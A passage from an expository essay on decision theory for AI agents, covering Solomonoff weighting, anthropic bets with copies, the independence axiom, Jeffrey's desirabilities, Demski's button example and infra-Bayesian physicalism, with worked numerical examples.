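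Dai disagreed in the comments on Kosoy's essay. The number 10^100 has a short description, but most numbers of similar size take about 330 bits to write down. Step 10^100 therefore gets about 10^85 times the weight of a typical step of similar size, and Dai wasn't sure why anyone should care so much more about times that are easy to name. Kosoy answered that some penalty for remote places is necessary, or Boltzmann brains would dominate the total. Dai agreed, but asked why it should be this penalty. He suggested that Solomonoff's weights may only limit how much a being of finite complexity can care about each universe, without determining how much it should.

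Kosoy then suggested picturing reality as a universal computer running on random bits. Pieces of a universe that are easy to locate appear more often at the start of an output, so there are more instances of them. Dai asked how we know that reality is like that, which universal computer it is, and why only the output counts. To print a universe from step 10^100 onwards, the computer first has to compute all the earlier steps. If those unprinted steps also count, the printed part is a tiny share of the whole.

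Kosoy conceded that the second question is easier to answer under the opposite view, in which only the product of utility and weight is meaningful. Changing the computer is then equivalent to changing the utility function, which is the exchange from the well example applied to every universe at once. But the problem of easily named times remains. Kosoy noted that if utility functions have to be computable, none of them can cancel the advantage that the weights give those times.

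Kosoy and Dai also disagreed about universes that no computer can generate, which Solomonoff's weights leave out. Kosoy imagined finding an alien device that seems to answer correctly whether any program will ever halt, which no computer can do. Dai thought we should come to believe in the device after enough successful tests, but an agent with Solomonoff's prior never could. Kosoy replied that some computable theory would always explain the answers so far, and that uncomputable objects exist only as products of our manipulation of symbols. Dai said he would need much stronger arguments before building that assumption into an AI that might be unable to reason its way out of it.

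### One coin, two copies

The conversion assumes that every world contains exactly one complete history of the agent. This assumption fails if the universe is large enough to repeat itself or if a machine can copy people. Armstrong (2011), in *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs*, gives an example. Someone tosses a fair coin and creates one copy of an agent if it lands heads, or two copies in identical rooms if it lands tails. Each copy wakes up without knowing how the coin landed or whether there is another copy.

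Philosophers disagree about how likely tails is from inside the room. "Halfers" say 1/2, because the coin was fair and the agent was bound to wake up somewhere. "Thirders" say 2/3, because two of the three possible awakenings follow tails. Their name comes from the 1/3 they assign to heads.

Now offer every copy a ticket that costs x and pays 1 on tails. The copies are identical, so they all buy or all refuse. If the agent adds up the copies' gains, buying is worth

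½ · (−x) + ½ · 2(1 − x) = 1 − 1.5x

and any price below 2/3 is worth paying. If it averages the gains over the copies that exist, buying is worth ½ · (−x) + ½ · (1 − x) = ½ − x, and the limit is 1/2. An agent that adds therefore bets like a thirder and one that averages bets like a halfer, although neither calculation used anything except the odds of the coin.

Armstrong's anthropic decision theory generalizes this. It uses the coin's ordinary probability, the agent's utility function and the fact that the copies all make the same decision, without assigning a probability to the agent being in one room or the other. Much of the dispute then becomes a question of how the copies value one another. Selfish agents are harder to handle, because Armstrong finds two ways to define selfishness towards one's own copies, and they lead to different decisions.

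One can't infer a copy's probability for tails from the price it will pay either. A copy that gives tails 2/3 and considers only its own ticket will pay up to 2/3, and so will a copy that gives tails 1/2 and takes responsibility for both tickets. The factor of two for the second copy can go into the weight or the utility, but not both. A copy that gave tails 2/3 and also took responsibility for both tickets would pay up to 0.80, and at a price of 0.75 it would lose an average of 0.125 per run of the experiment.

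The conversion can handle the copies if the designer makes the same decision. The history "wake up, buy the ticket" has a utility of 2/3 − x with thirder weights and 1/2 − x with halfer weights. Which weights are right depends on whether U adds or averages, and the copies can't determine that from anything they observe.

Barlow (2025), in *Inference by Multiple Identical Observers*, thinks that probabilities can still be made precise here. Besides a mild technical condition, he sets two requirements. A copy that knows which rooms are occupied should consider itself equally likely to be in any of them, and a copy that learns its room number should agree about the coin with an outsider who has checked that the room is occupied. Apart from some unusual cases, only the thirder's probabilities, which weight each outcome by its number of observers, meet both requirements. If the copies must also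 keep the outsider's original odds, no probabilities meet all the requirements unless the number of observers is fixed in advance.

Both the halfer and thirder positions have counterintuitive consequences. If the second copy would be woken a day later, a halfer who learns that it is the first day has to assign heads a probability of 2/3, even if nobody has tossed the fair coin yet. A thirder who accepts some plausible extensions of thirder reasoning has to be certain that the universe is infinite before seeing any evidence. Barlow agrees with Armstrong that bets can't settle which position is right until someone specifies how a copy should value the other copies' gains.

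### Why take a linear average at all?

Every method so far multiplies weights by utilities and adds the products. The usual justification is a theorem of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. The theorem's most disputed premise is the independence axiom, which requires an agent that prefers A to B to also prefer a gamble that gives A with probability p, and C otherwise, over the same gamble with B in place of A.

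In the two-world example, action a is worth 1 only in world A and action b only in world B. Suppose both worlds exist and matter equally, and the agent would rather toss a coin between a and b than give everything to one world. This preference violates the independence axiom, because if a and b are equally good, a coin toss between them can't be better than either.

The standard argument against such an agent is that it can be exploited. Once the toss has come up a, the agent prefers tossing again to doing a, and will pay a small fee to do so. The next toss puts it in the same position. Armstrong describes the general pattern, in which agents that violate independence change their preferences once part of a gamble has been resolved.

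But the agent pays the fee only if it decides again after the toss. An updateless agent chose the policy of doing whatever the coin said, and that policy still gives both worlds an even chance, so it does a and pays nobody. Garrabrant concludes that the case for independence, and therefore for maximizing expected utility, depends on assuming that the agent stops caring about the ways its observations could have turned out. He says every argument for utility that he knows of makes this assumption.

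His alternative is to average geometrically, which means raising each utility to the power of its weight and multiplying the results. With weights of 0.9 for world A and 0.1 for world B, the two methods compare like this:

| Policy | Utility in A | Utility in B | Linear average | Geometric average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| always a | 1 | 0 | 0.90 | 0 |
| a with probability 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.82 | 0.72 |
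| toss a fair coin | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The linear average gives everything to world A. The geometric average is highest when the agent chooses a with a probability of exactly 0.9, so each world gets a share equal to its weight, and an observer could read the weights off the agent's behaviour. The geometric average also stops weight and utility from being interchangeable. Halving all the utilities in world B multiplies every policy's score by the same number, so the best policy stays the same, but doubling B's weight changes the best probability from 0.9 to 0.82.

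But a geometric average requires the agent's utilities to have a meaningful zero. Adding 1 to every utility in both worlds would make "always a" the policy with the highest geometric average. The same shift wouldn't change how a linear average ranks the policies.

A geometric average ranks policies exactly as a linear average of the logarithms does, so an agent that treated every kind of chance geometrically would still be maximizing expected utility, but with a different utility function. Garrabrant's method differs from expected utility maximization only if the agent averages linearly over its own coin tosses and geometrically over worlds, as in the table. The method then needs a boundary between the two kinds of chance. De Blanc raised a similar doubt about the boundary between uncertainty about models and uncertainty about states.

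Counterfactual mugging doesn't violate the independence axiom, though it can seem to. On tails alone, keeping $100 is better than paying it, yet the policy of paying is better once heads is included. But the axiom compares gambles that share the same C, and here C would be the result on heads, which is $10,000 for the policy of paying and nothing for the policy of refusing. An agent therefore can't evaluate tails in isolation, but it can still maximize expected utility over whole policies, which is how Dai's theory and its relatives define the best choice.

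A defender of linear averages can also say that even if the argument from exploitation fails, a theory of rational choice needs some standard of coherence. It isn't obvious what an updateless agent's choice should cohere with, since the agent chooses one policy, once, under one prior. Garrabrant accepts that nobody has a finished alternative. He claims only that anyone convinced by the usual argument for independence should, by the same reasoning, accept an argument for updating, and that an agent that updates would want to rewrite itself.

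This dispute matters more for the conversion to utilities over observations than for decision theory in general. In the two-world example there are only two histories, "chose a" and "chose b". If a table gives them utilities x and y, a policy that chooses a with probability q scores qx + (1 − q)y. That score is highest at q = 0 or q = 1, unless x = y, in which case it is the same for every q. No table can make 0.9 the single best probability, so an agent that averages geometrically over worlds has to evaluate whole policies and can't use E[U | h].

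## Starting from the values of propositions

Every method so far has started with U, a utility for each complete world, and derived the value of a history from it. In the 1960s, the philosopher Richard Jeffrey proposed a theory in which an agent has a probability and a desirability for every proposition it can consider, such as "the well is clean", "the strip shows 'clean'" or "I leave the well alone". A history is also a proposition, so its desirability doesn't have to be derived from U.

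### The averaging rule

Jeffrey gives logically equivalent propositions the same desirability and adds one further rule. If A and B can't both be true, and at least one of them has a positive probability, then

V(A or B) = [P(A) · V(A) + P(B) · V(B)] / [P(A) + P(B)]

The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* illustrates the rule with a picnic. If two parks are equally convenient, hearing that the picnic will be in one or the other is just as good as hearing that it will be in the first. Desirabilities therefore don't add up as probabilities do. If one park is better, the value of hearing "one or the other" lies between the values of the two parks, closer to the value of the more likely one.

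In the well example, the proposition that the strip shows "clean" and the keeper leaves the well alone covers two cases. Its desirability is 1 if the water is clean and 0 if it is poisoned. Let q be the probability that the keeper leaves the well alone after a "clean" reading. The two cases then have probabilities 0.54q and 0.04q, and the rule gives 0.54q / 0.58q = 0.931, the same number as the conversion.

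The probability q cancels, just as the policy did in the conversion, but only if it isn't zero. If an agent is certain it will treat the well, the desirability of leaving it alone is undefined, so the agent can compare its options only while it has some doubt about what it will do.

### An observation is one more proposition

When the agent learns that E is true, its new desirability for A is its old desirability for "A and E", as long as what it ultimately cares about hasn't changed. So after a "clean" reading, leaving the well alone is as desirable as "the strip shows 'clean' and I leave the well alone" was before.

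A tautology is true whatever happens, so its desirability is the agent's overall expectation. For a keeper who is almost certain to follow the strip, this expectation is about 0.834. A "clean" reading raises it to 0.931 and a "poison" reading lowers it to 0.7.

The rule also works backwards. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* derives a formula that recovers the probability of any proposition A, provided the agent isn't indifferent about it:

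P(A) = [V(tautology) − V(not A)] / [V(A) − V(not A)]

When the keeper follows the strip, a clean well is worth 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.97 to them, and a poisoned well is worth 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63. The formula gives (0.834 − 0.63) / (0.97 − 0.63) = 0.6, which is the prior.

Jeffrey's agent also treats its own options as propositions. *Coherent Care* describes them as events that the agent can make true, whereas Savage's options are functions that assign an outcome to each state of the world. A policy can also be a proposition, which helps with the game in which Omega does good that nobody sees. No single utility for "heads" worked in that game, but "heads, and my policy is to pay" can have a desirability of 10,000 while "heads, and my policy is to refuse" has 0.

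However, the theory doesn't settle whether the agent should compare actions or policies. In XOR Blackmail, an owner who has received the letter has termites if and only if they refuse to pay, so paying has a desirability of −100 and refusing −10,000. An owner who compares actions after the letter arrives will therefore pay, even though refusing is the better policy.

### Why there need be no complete worlds

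The averaging rule connects a proposition's value to the values of more detailed propositions, without requiring the agent to start with the details. Suppose the keeper initially assigns a value of 0.931 to the history in which it leaves the well alone after a "clean" reading. It then considers a second poison that the strip can't detect, and gives it a 5% chance. If the history is worth 0 with the second poison and 0.98 without it, the average is 0.95 × 0.98 = 0.931, so the original value doesn't need to change.

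The keeper could next ask who will drink the water, then what each of them will do the following day, and so on. A world would be a proposition so detailed that nothing could be added to it. Jeffrey's rule doesn't refer to such propositions, and the standard axioms for his theory rule them out by requiring that every proposition with a positive probability can be split further.

*Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* takes an intermediate position, starting from "concerns", which are propositions detailed enough to settle everything the agent cares about. The keeper had three: clean water without treatment, clean water with treatment, and poisoned water. An agent with such a list can apply the conversion to it and ignore all further details. The list has to be complete, though, and the keeper's was incomplete if the keeper also cared about the second poison.

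Savage's theory, by contrast, requires preferences over every function from states to outcomes, including one that gives the village untreated clean water when the well is poisoned. Herrmann, Mohseni and Levinstein (2025), in *Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory*, see it as an advantage of Jeffrey's theory that the agent need not consider things it believes are impossible. They also want an agent to have beliefs about everything it can think of, including itself, and Jeffrey's theory allows this because it treats the agent's own actions as ordinary propositions.

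### What preferences leave undetermined

An agent might have only preferences, such as preferring that A be true rather than B, with no numbers attached. Bolker (1967), in *A Simultaneous Axiomatization of Utility and Subjective Probability*, interprets a theorem about when probabilities and desirabilities exist that match such preferences. Apart from continuity, the theorem needs two main conditions:

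- Averaging: if the agent prefers A to B and they can't both be true, then "A or B" ranks between them.
- Impartiality: suppose A and B are equally desirable, and C is worse and incompatible with both. If A is more probable than B, then "A or C" should be better than "B or C", because C gets less weight. If the agent is indifferent between the two combinations, A and B must be equally probable, and the test has to give the same result for any other proposition in place of C.

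Averaging alone is too weak, because it allows preferences that no pair of probabilities and desirabilities can represent.

Even with both conditions, preferences may not determine the probabilities. For a keeper who expects to follow the strip, multiply each proposition's probability by its desirability plus 0.166, and divide its desirability by the same number:

| Proposition | Probability | Desirability | New probability | New desirability |
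|---|---|---|---|---|
| strip "clean", well left alone, water clean | 0.54 | 1 | 0.630 | 0.858 |
| strip "clean", well left alone, water poisoned | 0.04 | 0 | 0.007 | 0 |
| strip "clean", well left alone | 0.58 | 0.931 | 0.636 | 0.849 |
| strip "poison", well treated | 0.42 | 0.7 | 0.364 | 0.808 |

The new numbers obey the averaging rule and rank every proposition as before. But under them, a keeper who sees a "clean" reading is 99% confident that the water is clean, instead of 93%.

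This resembles the exchange of weight for utility between universes, but it allows much less freedom. In that exchange, each universe could have any positive factor, because only the agent's choices had to stay the same. Bolker's preferences also cover things the agent can't bring about, such as whether it would rather hear that the well had been clean or poisoned all along. The factor therefore has to be c · V + d for every proposition, with the same c and d throughout. (An observer who sees only the keeper's actions won't learn these extra preferences.)

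*An Existence Theorem for The Logic of Decision* distinguishes cases with this freedom from those in which the probabilities are unique. The factor must be positive for every proposition, so if desirabilities have neither an upper nor a lower limit, c has to be 0 and the probabilities can't change. But under de Blanc's assumptions, a utility function without limits has no defined expectation for an agent that considers every computable environment, so such an agent can't make its probabilities unique in this way.

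### Demski's case against utility functions

Demski (2020), in *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions*, uses Jeffrey's theory to oppose a view that he calls "reductive utility". It has three premises:

1. An agent's beliefs are about worlds, and each world is a complete physical configuration of the universe.
2. The agent's preferences are a utility function on those worlds.
3. A computer could calculate that function to any desired precision.

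Demski hasn't seen this view written down and defended, and he accepts that he may be attacking a straw man. But he expects that many people hold at least a good part of it.

The premise about physical worlds assumes a lowest level of description, made up of some basic stuff, such as particles or fields, and a set of independent statements about it that together determine everything else. A utility function on such worlds must itself identify whatever the agent cares about. The keeper's function would have to identify water, poison and villagers from the positions of particles. If physicists then replaced particles with something else in their theories, the function would need a new domain. De Blanc calls this an ontological crisis.

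Demski starts from the agent instead, which gives tables and quarks the same status because the agent infers both from experience. He finds it hard to believe that people have a utility function, even approximately, but much easier to believe that they have expectations about propositions.

The premise that preferences are a function of worlds also implies that an agent that knows every fact about a world can't be unsure how good that world is. If there are moral facts to be unsure about, they must follow from the physical facts.

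### A button that can always wait

Demski considers the computability premise the most critical and argues against it with an example. An agent can press a button on any day. Pressing it at any time is worth 1, and never pressing it is worth 0 (Demski uses 10 and −10). Each world is an infinite string of digits, with a 1 on the day of the press and a 0 on every other day.

No program can calculate this utility function. Suppose a program reads a string of zeros and has to give the utility to within 1/4. It must stop after some number of digits, say a thousand, and answer with at most 1/4. But it would give the same answer for a string whose first 1 comes on day 1,001, and that string has utility 1. A computable utility function can depend only slightly on what happens after a late enough day, but this one can change from 0 to 1 because of a single digit, however late it comes.

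This example doesn't undermine the premise about a lowest level, because the digits describe the button's world completely. It only shows that someone who considers this preference legitimate has to give up computability.

An agent that values propositions needs only a probability that it will ever press the button. Suppose it starts with a probability of 1/4 for never, 3/8 for the first day, 3/16 for the second and so on. The probability that it will eventually press the button starts at 0.75, then falls to 0.6 after one day without a press and to about 0.003 after ten. These numbers are easy to calculate even though the utility of the whole string isn't. Pressing now is worth 1 and waiting is worth less, so the agent presses.

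Demski doesn't present this as a solution to the procrastination paradox, a harder problem in which an agent always has a reason to wait. He would like to replace Jeffrey's fixed axioms with logical induction, a method for revising the probabilities of mathematical statements so that no simple betting strategy can keep exploiting them. Any way of updating expectations would then be acceptable if it was hard enough to exploit. But if waiting had some real benefit, an agent that updated this way could put off pressing the button forever while still believing it would press it one day. That belief is coherent, but the people who built the agent might strongly object to the result.

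### Ruling the button out

Kosoy had already discussed the button in *Anatomy of Multiversal Utility Functions* and attributed the problem to the utility function. The worlds in which the agent presses the button on day 10, day 100, day 1,000 and so on match the world without a press for longer and longer, so they approach it as a limit. But each of them has utility 1, while the limit has utility 0. Kosoy would accept only upper semicontinuous utility functions, which means that if a series of worlds approaches a limit, the limit must be worth at least as much as the value their utilities approach.

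For a button, this means that the advantage of pressing it over never pressing it must shrink toward zero as the press gets later. For example, a press on day t could be worth 0.99^t. Kosoy says that the condition resolves the procrastination paradox but leaves out the proof. The condition also helps in practice, because an agent deciding whether to invest in a search only has to know whether the search would succeed within some finite time, not whether it would ever succeed. Success after that time wouldn't justify the investment.

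The condition is weaker than the continuity that Wyeth and Hutter require. The utility function of the guard who must keep a gate shut forever meets it, because that function jumps up at the limit, from 0 to 1, rather than down. With finitely many actions and observations, any bounded utility function that meets the condition has a best policy, which explains why the guard had one.

Kosoy's condition answers Demski only if no one reasonably has the preference it excludes. Someone may want a wrongful conviction overturned eventually, with no date after which it stops mattering. The condition requires this preference to fade with time, which makes it easier to act on but changes what the person wanted.

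In a review of Demski's essay, Kosoy also doubts that desirabilities are easier to calculate than utilities. Suppose coin tosses produce a random program, and the button gets pressed on day n if that program halts after n steps. A computer can calculate the probability of any finite run of days. But the probability that the button ever gets pressed is Chaitin's constant, the probability that a random program halts, which no computer can calculate to arbitrary precision.

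So Demski's calculation was simple only because the prior was easy to work with. With a harder prior, an agent could still start from a rough guess and improve it, since Jeffrey's rule relates only finitely many propositions at a time and doesn't require the probability that something ever happens to equal an infinite sum over days. Logical induction would supply such guesses, but it doesn't guarantee that they approach the truth.

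### Which propositions, and who updates them?

In a review, Kosoy accepts that ontology is a real problem for utility functions but finds only a hint of a solution in Jeffrey's theory. A complete solution would specify the language in which the agent states its propositions and how their desirabilities change with observations, and would include a proof that the resulting agent behaves well.

The complaint about updating has less force when an observation is already one of the agent's propositions, because the agent's new desirabilities then follow from its old ones. The keeper's second poison is a harder case. Suppose the keeper judges that the history is worth 0.931 without that poison and 0 with it. With a 5% chance of the poison, the average is 0.884, which conflicts with the keeper's earlier value of 0.931. The averaging rule requires one of the numbers to change but doesn't determine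 which one. An agent with a utility function U on worlds could recalculate the value only if U already covered the second poison.

### A utility function without a lowest level

Kosoy's other reply is that an agent can keep a utility function without assuming a lowest level. In *Infra-Bayesian physicalism*, Kosoy and Appel develop a theory in which hypotheses may disagree about what physical states there are. The utility function depends on which computations the universe runs and on their results, so it has the same domain under every hypothesis. (Like infra-Bayesianism in general, the theory prepares for the worst case.)

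To connect the two sides, the theory needs a test for whether a universe runs a given computation, which Kosoy explains in an interview, Filan's *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy*. If the physical universe would look different had the computation given a different result, the universe runs that computation. If it would look the same, there is no reason to think the universe runs it. The agent finds itself in the same way, by looking for places where the universe runs the agent's program. The input the program receives there is what the agent would observe.

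This reverses the usual order, in which the agent describes everything in terms of its observations. The usual order can make strange hypotheses look simple. In Kosoy's example, someone throws a towel over a robot's camera. The hypothesis that the laws of physics change whenever every pixel is black takes few extra bits to describe in terms of the camera's input, but it is far more complicated to describe in terms of particles, because physically there is nothing special about a covered camera.

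The theory also lets an agent directly value things it never observes. A keeper could value the computations that make up a villager's life whether or not it ever saw the villager. But it couldn't value a real village differently from a simulated one, because both run the same computations. Kosoy notes that some people will find this objectionable and others liberating.

A much more serious problem with the original version was that an agent could never want a computation not to run, so the keeper couldn't want to prevent a villager's suffering as such. This "monotonicity principle" followed from the absence of a lowest level. A finer description of the universe might always reveal further computations, so an agent that prepares for the worst has to assume that any computation it dislikes may be running anyway.

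*Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* (2025) removes this restriction by keeping, roughly, only the possibilities in which as few computations run as the hypothesis allows. Under the new definition, narrowing down a hypothesis can add possibilities, when it should only remove them. An agent that knows nothing about how computations relate to physics also becomes confident that they have no connection. The essay describes the lack of a learning theory as the biggest remaining gap, since nobody has yet proved regret bounds for these agents.

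Kosoy's reply refutes the claim that a utility function needs a lowest level of description, by no longer defining utility over physical configurations. Demski also wanted to give up that domain, so the two agree more than the title of Demski's essay suggests. They still disagree about whether an agent must have a complete utility function over any domain at all. Someone has to specify which computations count as a villager drinking clean water, much as someone would have to write down the model of people that Kosoy's search for gliders needs.

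Jeffrey's theory lets the villagers start from the judgments they can make. They may be able to say how bad poisoned water would be compared with the trouble of treatment, without defining either in terms of particles or programs. Someone who does have a prior and a utility function on worlds loses nothing by using the theory, because their average utilities automatically obey Jeffrey's rule. But if the villagers' judgments are wrong but consistent with each other, checking them against the rule will not reveal the error, and an agent that adopts them will make the same mistakes.
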